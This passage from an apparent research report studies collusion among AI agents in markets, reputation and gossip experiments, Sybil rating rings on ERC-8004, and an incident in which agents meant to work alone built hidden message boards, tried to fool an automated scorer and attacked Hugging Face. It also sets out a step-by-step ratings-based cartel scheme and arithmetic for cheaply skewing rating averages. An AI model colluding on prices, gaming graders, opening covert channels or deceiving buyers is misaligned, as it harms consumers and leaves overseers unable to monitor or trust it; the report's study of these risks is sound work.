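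If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to approve as well. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Nine of the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs had begun by explicitly agreeing to waive the rule, and all nine kept to that agreement in every episode after the reward ended. Deleting past chat messages had little effect on the Gemini pairs that had made such agreements, probably because the agents had repeated the terms elsewhere in their memory.

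A member of a price cartel can earn more by undercutting the others, but an agent in this task gained nothing by rejecting its partner's work. The result therefore shows that a shared habit can outlast its cause, not that agents will keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them. Pilot runs in two markets could not show whether they would, because even fresh agents did not start out competing, so there was no normal behaviour to compare the colluders with.

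### Whether the instructions invite cartels

Most of these agents were told to make money or win and were given little other guidance. Agents in the LessWrong experiment were also told that another system handled risk checks, which were outside their mandate. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the presence of a seller-only channel as a hint to coordinate. An employee with no compliance training and a private line to every competitor might make the same mistake.

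Zeng and Rudzicz tested part of this by deleting the instruction to maximize survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints dropped from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's dropped to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and the rates for Gemini and all eight open-weight models changed little or not at all. The goal therefore matters a lot for some models, but removing it is not a general solution. Firms will ask their agents to make money anyway, and Fish and colleagues found high prices under instructions that looked harmless. It is less realistic that the agents had no legal instructions. The LessWrong post lists adding an explicit rule to obey antitrust law as a test still to be done.

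In simulations, agents may also do things they would avoid if they thought doing so would harm real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was probably against the rules, and Andon Labs thinks it generally refused out of fear of consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited ethics as its reason for refusing.

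Knowing that a setting is simulated does not make every offence acceptable to a model. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect, and that price-fixing and mild deception are harder to flag than fraud. If that is right, agents in real markets may collude where they don't expect to be detected.

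## How shared reputation records sustain cooperation and cartels

In the markets described so far, the same few sellers usually met in every round, so a seller that lost customers to a price cutter could retaliate directly. On an open network, an agent may deal with a stranger only once. If the stranger cheats, the agent is unlikely to be able to retaliate, so the cheat has little to fear unless other agents learn what it did, as they can from a shared reputation record.

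### Helping those who helped others

The standard model of this problem is the donation game. Agents meet in random pairs, and one agent in each pair decides whether to pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. If all agents help, they all gain in the long run, but in any single meeting the donor does better by keeping its money. The recipient won't get a chance to return the favour, so any reward has to come from someone else. Under indirect reciprocity, it comes from agents who help those who have helped others.

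*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains a simple reputation system that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. Each player has an image score, which rises by one point when the player helps someone and falls by one when the player refuses. Players help only those with a good score.

Suppose an agent knows its partner's record with probability *q*, and helps whenever it doesn't know. If everyone else follows this rule, an agent that gives once and receives once earns *b* − *c* by helping. An agent that never helps saves the cost but gets nothing from partners that know its record, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping pays if

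$$b-c>(1-q)\,b,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{c}{b}$$

If an agent gives up 1 unit of payoff to help and the recipient gains 5, agents need to know their partner's record in just over a fifth of meetings. If the recipient gains only 2, they need to know it in more than half.

People behave somewhat like this. In an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski, 80 Swiss students played under pseudonyms in groups of ten. A student could pay 2 francs to give another student 4, and everyone could see the receiver's earlier choices. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports that such experiments show people are more inclined to help those who have helped others.

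Image scores penalize agents that punish cheats. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, just as if it had refused an honest partner. It would do better to help everyone, which would let cheats thrive again. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes later models in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once players sometimes failed to help by accident. Ohtsuki and Iwasa then identified eight rules for assigning reputations, the "leading eight", that can withstand such errors. Under all of them, an agent with a good reputation keeps it when it refuses to help an agent with a bad one. A useful record, including one kept by a cartel, therefore has to show whom an agent refused as well as how often.

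### Fifty strangers

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that strangers can sustain cooperation if they punish people who cheated someone else. To see how much difference this makes, suppose 50 agents meet in random pairs every round. An agent gains 1 immediately by cheating and loses 0.5 in each round that a partner punishes it, and the discount factor is 0.95.

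If only the cheated partner punishes, the cheat has a 1 in 49 chance of meeting it in any later round. If everyone reads the record, every later partner punishes. The expected losses are

$$\frac{1}{49}\times 0.5\times\frac{0.95}{1-0.95}\approx 0.19\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times\frac{0.95}{1-0.95}=9.5$$

An agent clearly gains by cheating in a market where agents remember only their own dealings, but it loses far more than it gains if they share a record. The record doesn't have to reach every agent to deter cheating. Each agent willing to punish adds 0.19 to the cheat's expected loss, so six of the 49 are enough to make the loss exceed the gain. Punishment can also be temporary. If all partners punish for three rounds and then forgive, the cheat loses about 1.35, which is still more than it gained.

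In a market this small, very patient agents, with a discount factor of at least 0.99, could do without a record because the threat of retaliation from the cheated partner alone would deter cheating. In a market of 5,000 agents, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.9999. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that one-to-one reciprocity also requires perfect recall of past dealings, which people lack in larger groups. Software can remember every partner, but it would still meet each one less often in a larger market.

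Kandori also found that punishment can work without a record if it is contagious. Each agent that is cheated starts cheating everyone it meets, and its victims do the same. In the example, nearly all 50 agents would be cheating within about eight rounds, so the original cheat would soon run out of honest partners. This threat can deter cheating under the right conditions, but a single mistake can ruin the market for everyone. The threat also works only if victims are willing to spread the cheating, even though they would gain from slowing the collapse. With a record, agents can punish only the cheat.

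The best-known historical example comes from the economic historian Avner Greif's study of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods. Greif argued that the merchants reported dishonest agents in their letters and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member of the group. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie have disputed this account, arguing that the traders relied on courts much more than Greif allowed.

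### Reputation among language models

Vallinder and Hughes ran one of the early tests with language models. Twelve agents played 12 rounds of a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Agents never met the same partner twice, but each donor saw how its partner had recently behaved. The richer half then survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations.

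Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free riders, some of which depended on how a partner's own past partners had behaved. GPT-4o agents became less trusting over the generations. These models are now old and results varied between runs of the same model, so the ranking matters less than the finding that some models worked out reputation rules no one had programmed.

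#### Memory, gossip and choice of partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of gossip from that of agents' own judgments. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini wrote short assessments of each other with scores from −1 to 1, passed on gossip, and decided whom to stay in contact with. They played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and invested money with partners who could break their promises. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

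| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added very little once agents kept their own assessments. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can sustain cooperation by remembering partners and avoiding bad ones than that they can do so through a shared record. Some agents also started with generous personalities, which probably made cooperation easier. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so agents that relied on it would have heard few warnings.

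#### Gossip when partners never meet again

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in which no pair of agents met twice. Nine agents played the donation game, where a donor can give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. After each donation or refusal, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The agents' instructions described them as self-interested and far-sighted.

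In theory, nobody should help without public messages. With them, helping can be worthwhile if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*, or 0.2. If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation should unravel, as it does in a cartel with a known end date. The table gives the share of donors that helped.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
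| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

The first four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, mostly behaved as the theory predicts, although Kimi-K2 helped too often when the future counted for little. GPT-4o mini helped almost regardless of the incentives once there was gossip. The stronger models' behavior is worrying for markets because it suggests that they cooperate when it benefits them, and would do the same in a profitable cartel. The instructions may have contributed, since they explained how to check whether deviating would be beneficial, but Zhu and colleagues report that removing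 this explanation mainly affected some weaker models.

The wording of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention for what the numbers meant. Even with a convention, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

#### A public score that didn't help

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a more complex market. In it, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one good and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Programs that always cheated joined in three waves, and by round 151 there were 16 of them.

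In every version, agents could send private and public messages and see a history of their own dealings. Ng and Shen then added one mechanism at a time. The figures below are the honest agents' average gain in each round, summed across rounds.

| Added mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats yet | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Public score, and freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
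| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

The public score left honest agents slightly worse off than messages alone. One reason may be how the simulation calculated it. Every agent started at 1.0, and each trade moved the score a tenth of the way towards 1 for success or 0 for cheating. A newcomer could therefore cheat six times and still have a score above 0.5, and a trader that cheated in every tenth deal would average about 0.9. This can't be the whole explanation, because the market with the score was behind before the cheats arrived.

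Each version was run only once, so the differences could also be due to chance. Agents without a score could still learn about each other's conduct from public warnings. The experiment therefore tested whether an official score improves on memory and word of mouth, and in these runs it did not. A score was more useful when agents could also drop bad partners and seek out better ones, as in Ren and colleagues' study.

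The mediator worked because neither side could cheat in a trade that both had handed over to it. Ng and Shen report a similar result from *CoopEval* (2026), which compared repeated play, reputation, contracts and mediation in simpler games and found that contracts and mediation were the most effective.

#### How far information travels

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) varied how far learning agents shared their opinions of each other, from not at all to the whole population, and found that this affected cooperation in both games tested. The agents' training rewards depended partly on their own reputations, so some of the pressure to cooperate came from the design. Wu also cites a theoretical result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if agents form their opinions independently. A shared record helps by giving all agents the same information about whom to punish.

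### How the same record could support a cartel

The arithmetic for the 50 strangers is the same whatever the group counts as cheating. If the agents count a low price as cheating, the record can help them keep prices high.

Suppose ten courier firms each run an agent that sets prices and also passes parcels to the other nine for addresses outside its own area. The agents rate each other on a shared record. A firm that undercuts the usual price earns an extra 1 a week, and the parcels that each rival passes to it are worth 0.2 a week. A cartel could then work like this:

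1. One firm cuts its price. Its rivals see the new price or notice that customers are leaving.
2. A rival that has lost a customer gives the price cutter a bad rating. It doesn't have to mention the price, since "unreliable partner" will do.
3. Other agents read the rating and stop passing parcels to the price cutter. If one rival refuses, the price cutter loses 0.2 and is still 0.8 ahead. If all nine refuse, it loses 1.8 and would have done better to keep its price up. Six refusals are enough to make the cut unprofitable.
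4. Agents that refuse to deal with the price cutter keep their good ratings, and agents that go on dealing with it get bad ones. Otherwise each firm would leave the refusing to others, because it gives up business by refusing.
5. Firms that hold the price get good ratings and the most parcels. The price cutter can recover its standing by raising its price again.

This punishment costs the other firms less than a price war, in which every seller gives up profit and customers benefit. Here the price cutter bears most of the loss, and the other firms' customers keep paying the high price. An investigator who looked only for falling prices after an undercut would miss the punishment.

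The scheme works only if the price cutter needs something from its rivals. A seller that buys its stock elsewhere and sells only to the public has little to fear from a boycott by other sellers. But if a marketplace uses ratings to decide which sellers shoppers see first, a seller with a bad rating loses customers even if no one refuses to deal with it.

#### What supports this

A brief literature search found no published experiment testing whether AI agents would run a cartel through ratings, though it could have missed one. The steps above are inferred from theory and from what human traders have done.

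A close human precedent is *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1914. Associations of lumber retailers circulated lists of wholesalers that had sold directly to consumers. The lists contained no instruction to stop buying from these wholesalers, but the Court concluded that getting members to stop was their purpose and natural effect, and ruled against the associations. The retailers used a shared list much as a cartel might use one to punish a rival for a low price, though they were protecting their trade from competition by their own suppliers.

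Language models have shown most of the necessary skills separately. When Zhu and colleagues placed an agent that never helped anyone among their cooperative agents, the others criticized it publicly and helped it less as the reports accumulated. Agents in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on price floors by the third round. It is unknown whether agents would combine these skills by rating a rival down for charging too little, especially if they couldn't first agree on what a bad rating meant. Bare numbers failed in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a cartel whose agents don't communicate might struggle to do this. An agent that reads "unreliable partner" may conclude that the firm loses parcels rather than that it charges too little.

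*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices alone don't show that sellers are enforcing a cartel. A good experiment on ratings would force one seller to cut its price, as in the tests on Q-learning sellers, then track its ratings and how much business its rivals still gave it. Repeating the experiment with the ratings hidden would show whether they had kept prices up.

### Who writes the ratings and what they measure

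A record is most likely to help the public if customers write it. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market in which six buyers could publicly review six sellers. A seller could save money by supplying a poor product, and buyers could choose an expensive customized version, a cheap standard one or nothing. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the reasoning model, sellers supplied high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them. Buyers' average gain per round rose from 1.06 to 2.93, and sellers' from 1.06 to 1.91. With GPT-4o mini, reviews raised the rate of high quality only from 0% to 13%. Prices were fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether reviews would also protect buyers from a cartel.

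Customers can report only what they notice. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a seller rating for a marketplace that sees complaints but can't check the sellers' claims. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If a seller's current rating is *r*, between 0 and 1, and the complaint rate is *D*, the rating falls by

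$$k\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

before a small automatic recovery. Here *k* sets the overall severity. In their simulation, τ was about 0.075, so a seller lost nothing if at most 7.5% of its buyers complained, which protected honest sellers from mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, each complaint above that level cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as a seller with a rating of zero. Yang and colleagues chose this because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each lie leads to fewer complaints.

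Under competitive pressure, the sellers' agents invented product features in 63–80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. They invented far fewer when a fall in their rating was followed by a reminder to consider what had caused it. Stating the rating rule in their instructions didn't have the same effect. Ratings may therefore do little to discipline an agent that never connects its lost sales with its own conduct.

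A complaint system like this can catch a seller that lies about waterproofing, but it would probably miss a cartel. If all ten couriers charge the same high price, a customer has no lower price to compare it with and no particular reason to complain about any one firm. Customer ratings can still weaken the cartel by rewarding a firm that cuts its price, if they outweigh its rivals' ratings. Suppose the price cutter gets one star from each of three rivals and serves 40 happy customers. If all 40 give it five stars, its average is 4.7. If only two of them leave a rating, its average is 2.6, and a reader would probably take it for a bad firm.

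Rivals have much stronger reasons to leave ratings than customers do. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning agent that chose its donations and its ratings of others purely to increase its future income. It was not paid directly for ratings, but it learned how each one would change other agents' behaviour and eventually affect its own income. In a population that already rewarded helpfulness, it did almost as well as it would have under full cooperation. In a population that rewarded high prices, the same kind of agent would presumably learn to rate its rivals by their prices.

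A marketplace can limit this by accepting ratings only from agents that have paid for something, and by asking about delivery and accuracy instead of asking for a general verdict. It could also show customers' ratings separately from competing sellers' ratings. The ERC-8004 registry is meant for clients' ratings, which makes it a better starting point than the karma scores on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents vote on each other's posts. But an agent can be both a client and a competitor, as the couriers are when they pass each other parcels. A seller with enough Sybil identities can also pose as its own satisfied customers.

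## Manipulated ratings and rating rings

A reputation record protects honest agents only if its ratings come from real dealings and reflect what the raters thought. People distort ratings on human marketplaces in several ways, and software agents can use all of them. The methods differ in how many operators take part, which affects whether a false record is evidence of collusion.

| Method | How it works | Operators involved |
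|---|---|---|
| Mutual praise | Agents give each other top ratings whatever the service was like | Two or more, by agreement |
| Paid ratings | A seller offers money or a discount for a good rating | Two or more, by agreement |
| Retaliation | An agent answers a bad rating with a bad rating, so others hesitate to complain | One, acting against another |
| Sybil identities | An operator rates its own agent from accounts that look like customers | One |

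A rating ring is a group of accounts that give each other good ratings. If ten independent firms form a ring, each can collect nine good ratings without serving anyone well. One firm with ten accounts can produce the same record by itself, so you can't tell from the ratings alone whether ten firms colluded or one firm committed fraud.

### How eBay dealt with retaliation

eBay originally let the buyer and the seller rate each other after every sale. A cheated buyer had a reason to keep quiet, because the seller could wait for the buyer's rating and answer a complaint in kind. A buyer who had received mediocre service had a reason to praise it anyway, in the hope of getting praise back. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied this problem in *Engineering Trust* (2013), using eBay's records and laboratory markets.

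Two changes to rating systems each made ratings more accurate and trade more efficient in laboratory tests. Under blind feedback, neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the time for rating has run out. Under detailed seller ratings, buyers also score sellers anonymously on points such as delivery time, and sellers have no equivalent score to give in return. eBay introduced detailed seller ratings in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all.

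Anonymity is harder to provide on a public blockchain. Anyone can see which address left each rating on ERC-8004, so a seller can identify a critic and, if the critic also sells something, rate it down in return. Members of a ring can also check that the others have praised them as promised. Blind feedback, in which neither side sees the other's rating before submitting its own, would be easier to provide. Each agent could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its rating, then reveal the rating once the other side had published its fingerprint. This would discourage retaliation but wouldn't stop a ring, whose members have already agreed on their ratings.

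### Fake reviewers on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the protocol's launch in early 2026 to May 13. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings, and flagged most of the reviewers as Sybils.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
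| Agents with a rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid rating left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The protocol's only rule against self-praise is that an agent's owner or authorized operator cannot rate it, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task, so they had no visible link to a real transaction. The protocol doesn't check payment proofs, so including one doesn't show that a rating is honest. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a payment proof, the same share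 as for ratings with no evidence.

#### How the study flagged reviewers

Before an account can rate anyone, somebody has to send it a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer. If account A funded B and B funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on each. They counted reviewers that shared an original source of funds as Sybils.

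This rule can flag innocent people. If 200 strangers buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts, all 200 accounts may have the same first funder. The study excluded funds that came from smart contracts, but it doesn't mention excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets, and it gives no error rate.

The rule can also miss fakes, for example when an operator funds its accounts from several sources. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, which the rule ignores. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them made no further transactions.

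The largest flagged groups behaved in ways that unrelated customers would not. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on the chain. They submitted 6,295 of these within 24 hours, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

These reviewers may not all have been trying to win customers for someone. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ones. Flagged ratings raised scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points, but lowered them by 9.1 on BSC and by 0.2 on Base. On Base, more than 11,000 of the agents with flagged ratings had no registration file, so customers had no service description to go by. Promotion is a more plausible motive on Ethereum, where 81% of the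 agents that advertised a service had flagged ratings, and those ratings raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points.

The study's method looks for accounts with a common source of money, so it tends to detect single operators acting alone and doesn't show collusion between independent ones. Ten separate firms that rated each other highly and paid their own fees would look like ten ordinary customers. The study is strong evidence that an open record can fill with automated ratings within months, but it can't show how often independent agents exchange favorable ratings.

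### One rating against 1,552

ERC-8004 has no official score. It stores individual ratings and calculates a plain average for whichever reviewers and categories the reader selects. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one more rating of *v* makes the mean (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). To move the mean to a target *t*, an attacker therefore needs a single rating of

$$v=(n+1)\,t-nm$$

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To bring that mean down to 0, an attacker would submit one rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,045. The contract accepts this rating because the field also holds quantities such as revenue and response times, and it allows any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸.

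Restricting scores to between 0 and 100 would block this attack, but others would still be cheap. An attacker would then need 171 ratings of 0 to lower the same agent's average to 90. At the median prices in the table, that would cost about $0.46 on Base or $9.41 on Ethereum. Most agents have far fewer ratings. On each chain, the median agent with scores on a 100-point scale needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

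Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, and limiting each reviewer's weight. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median makes a single extreme rating harmless, but 1,553 zeros would still reduce the score of an agent with 1,552 good ratings to zero, at a cost of $4.19 on Base. An operator can also avoid a limit per reviewer by opening more accounts. These repairs therefore achieve little while a new identity costs almost nothing.

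The paper also recommends requiring a verified payment for each rating. This would stop people from rating agents they had never dealt with. But a seller that owns its fake customers gets their payments back, and ring members that buy equal amounts from each other get back what they spend.

It is unknown how much harm the fake ratings have done. The protocol's documentation warns that averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and a careful buyer can select reviewers it trusts. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money. It did find a possible motive, since the median Base agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, which is 259 times the price of a rating.

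### Sellers that exploit ratings without being told to

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would cheat a rating system on their own initiative. In its simulated marketplace, TruthMarketTwin, GPT-4o agents act as both sellers and buyers. Sellers choose each product's true quality and the quality they advertise, while the platform fixes the prices. Buyers discover the true quality after paying and leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

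A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item, $1 on a low-quality item sold honestly, and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high quality. A buyer who fell for the false claim lost $4. The sellers' goal was profit, and they had no instruction to deceive anyone.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. In 63% of cases, sellers planned to abandon a bad record and return under a new identity, which amounts to using Sybil identities one at a time. In 43%, they planned to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings appeared.

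These figures measure stated intentions, and the questions may have suggested some of the schemes. The sales records are better evidence. On average, 45.8 of 357 sales in a run were counterfeit, or about 13%, but there were only five runs, the results varied a lot, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Each seller exploited the ratings for its own benefit, so this is not collusion either.

#### Deposits and complaint penalties

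Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit they call a warrant. The deposit for claiming high quality was $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. A seller who was caught lost $2 instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, while an honest seller of high quality earns $4, so honesty earns more once *p* exceeds one quarter.

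With deposits available, counterfeits fell to 14.0 of 461.6 sales, or about 3%, and both sellers and buyers earned more. In a further test, sellers received messages about a price war. Sellers in those runs cheated much less under either system, and deposits made little difference. There were 8.0 counterfeit sales with deposits and 9.8 without.

Deposits work only if someone can establish what the seller delivered. Yang and colleagues' complaint-based rating avoids this requirement, but its 7.5% allowance for complaints wouldn't protect a seller from a rival with Sybil identities. Suppose a seller has 100 real buyers, two of whom complain. Six fake buyers who all complain would push the complaint rate over the limit. Top-rated sellers would be the most attractive targets because they face the heaviest penalty.

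### Ratings based on payments

A marketplace could ignore written ratings and rely on what buyers have paid for. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) describes such a system for x402 payments. Suppose a buyer already uses seller A, and other customers of A also pay seller B. Anduin treats those customers' payments to B as a recommendation. The strength of the recommendation depends on the size of the payments that link the buyer to B through A and those customers.

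In the paper's example, the buyer has paid seller A $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to A and seller B, and another has paid $1 to each. The strictest version of the system rates B at 4 because no seller can score more than the buyer has spent. This cap produces many ties. The version that performed best multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers A and B share, here two, and rates B at 8.

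An attacker that owns B can create any number of fake customers, and their payments to B cost it only transaction fees. But to count as customers of A, they must also pay A, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that B's rating can't exceed the amount the attacker has paid A, however many accounts it creates.

They tested the system on 813 buyers who had spent a total of $41,331, and compared it with collaborative filtering, the common method of recommending what similar customers bought.

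| | Anduin | Collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ranking first for all 813 buyers | $8,259 | $358 |
| Cost of ranking in the top 25 for all 813 | $554 | $50 |
| Buyers whose next new seller ranked first | 22.8% | 23.2% |

Anduin was therefore about as accurate and much more expensive to manipulate, although the advantage shrinks if a seller only needs to appear somewhere on a long list. The 813 buyers were also a small and unusual group. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the data made another payment in the following month, and the test included only buyers that then tried an established seller for the first time.

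A buyer with no payment history gets no recommendations, and a new seller gets no rating until a suitable customer finds it. Payments are also a poor measure of satisfaction, because money paid to a cheat counts as much as money paid to a good seller. The lack of negative ratings helps competition in one way, because rivals can't punish a price cutter by rating it down.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. If seller A joined the ring and secretly returned the fake customers' payments, the attacker would again lose only the fees. Anduin therefore defends better against one operator with many accounts than against established sellers that collude.

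### Limits on what buyers can lose

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes ahead only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity. The payment reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the service. A good report frees the capacity and adds new trust in the seller, while a bad report permanently removes the reserved capacity.

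If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk with those accounts at any one time. In tests, this limit stayed the same when the fraudster added 10,000 fake accounts. When the researchers instead set spending limits by adding up positive ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of accounts.

The protection is expensive for small purchases. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, whereas the median x402 payment was $0.01 in Ramji and colleagues' data. A cheaper blockchain would narrow the gap. Many payments would also fail for lack of trust. On a network of 1,055 accounts built from real Ethereum transactions, Zhang and colleagues could approve 13% to 50% of sample payments, depending on how many chains they allowed and how long the chains could be. In simulated networks with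 more connections, nearly all payments went through under the looser limits.

The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to the total over time. If a cheated buyer doesn't report the fraud before the deadline, the system restores the trust and the fraudster can use it again.

False bad reports are also dangerous because each one removes trust along the whole chain, not just in the seller. With chains of up to ten links, an attacker that has paid honest agents $100 could destroy up to $900 of the trust between them. On the Ethereum-based network, the average damage was at most 3.6 times what the attacker had paid. Sellers could also use false reports to isolate a price cutter, by buying from it and reporting every purchase as bad.

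## Unplanned coordination in shared workspaces and agent networks

Besides ratings, an agent can leave other kinds of messages for strangers in almost any place that several agents can read and write to, including a shared folder, a code repository or a comment page. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this usually began among the company's own agents. One agent left a note or file in an outside system, mostly as a memory aid for itself. Other agents found it and realized they could use the same system to collaborate.

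Suppose two shops' agents share a courier's address book, which has a free-text field for each address. One agent writes "gate locked after six" to remind itself. The other shop's agent reads this, adds a correction, and later leaves a question. The two shops now have a message channel in a field the courier built for delivery notes.

Behaviour can spread when an agent reads about a trick, copies it and cites other agents' use of it as a reason. Agents can also do the same thing without copying each other, as when 18 of Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name. Anderson (2026) adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that something in a shared environment, such as a widely read web page, could lead many agents to act alike without any messages between them.

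### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to write to each other through a shared service for installing software, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They relied on AI models for much of the reading, and say these models were often unreliable.

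Agents created a shared message channel more than once. OpenAI dates the first message to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. In early July, engineers rebuilt the service after an outage, which happened to erase the messages. On July 8, agents started two new message boards about five hours apart. The agent that started the second didn't know about the first. It had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on its board.

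Many other agents were stuck too. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had different programs to attack, but they expected the same automated scorer to grade all their work, so a way to fool it would help everyone. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

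The agents didn't need any clues because they had already worked out the answers they had to submit. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got those answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do. They shared this mistaken belief on the board and kept working on the problem for days. The attack did not improve their scores.

#### How the agents organized themselves

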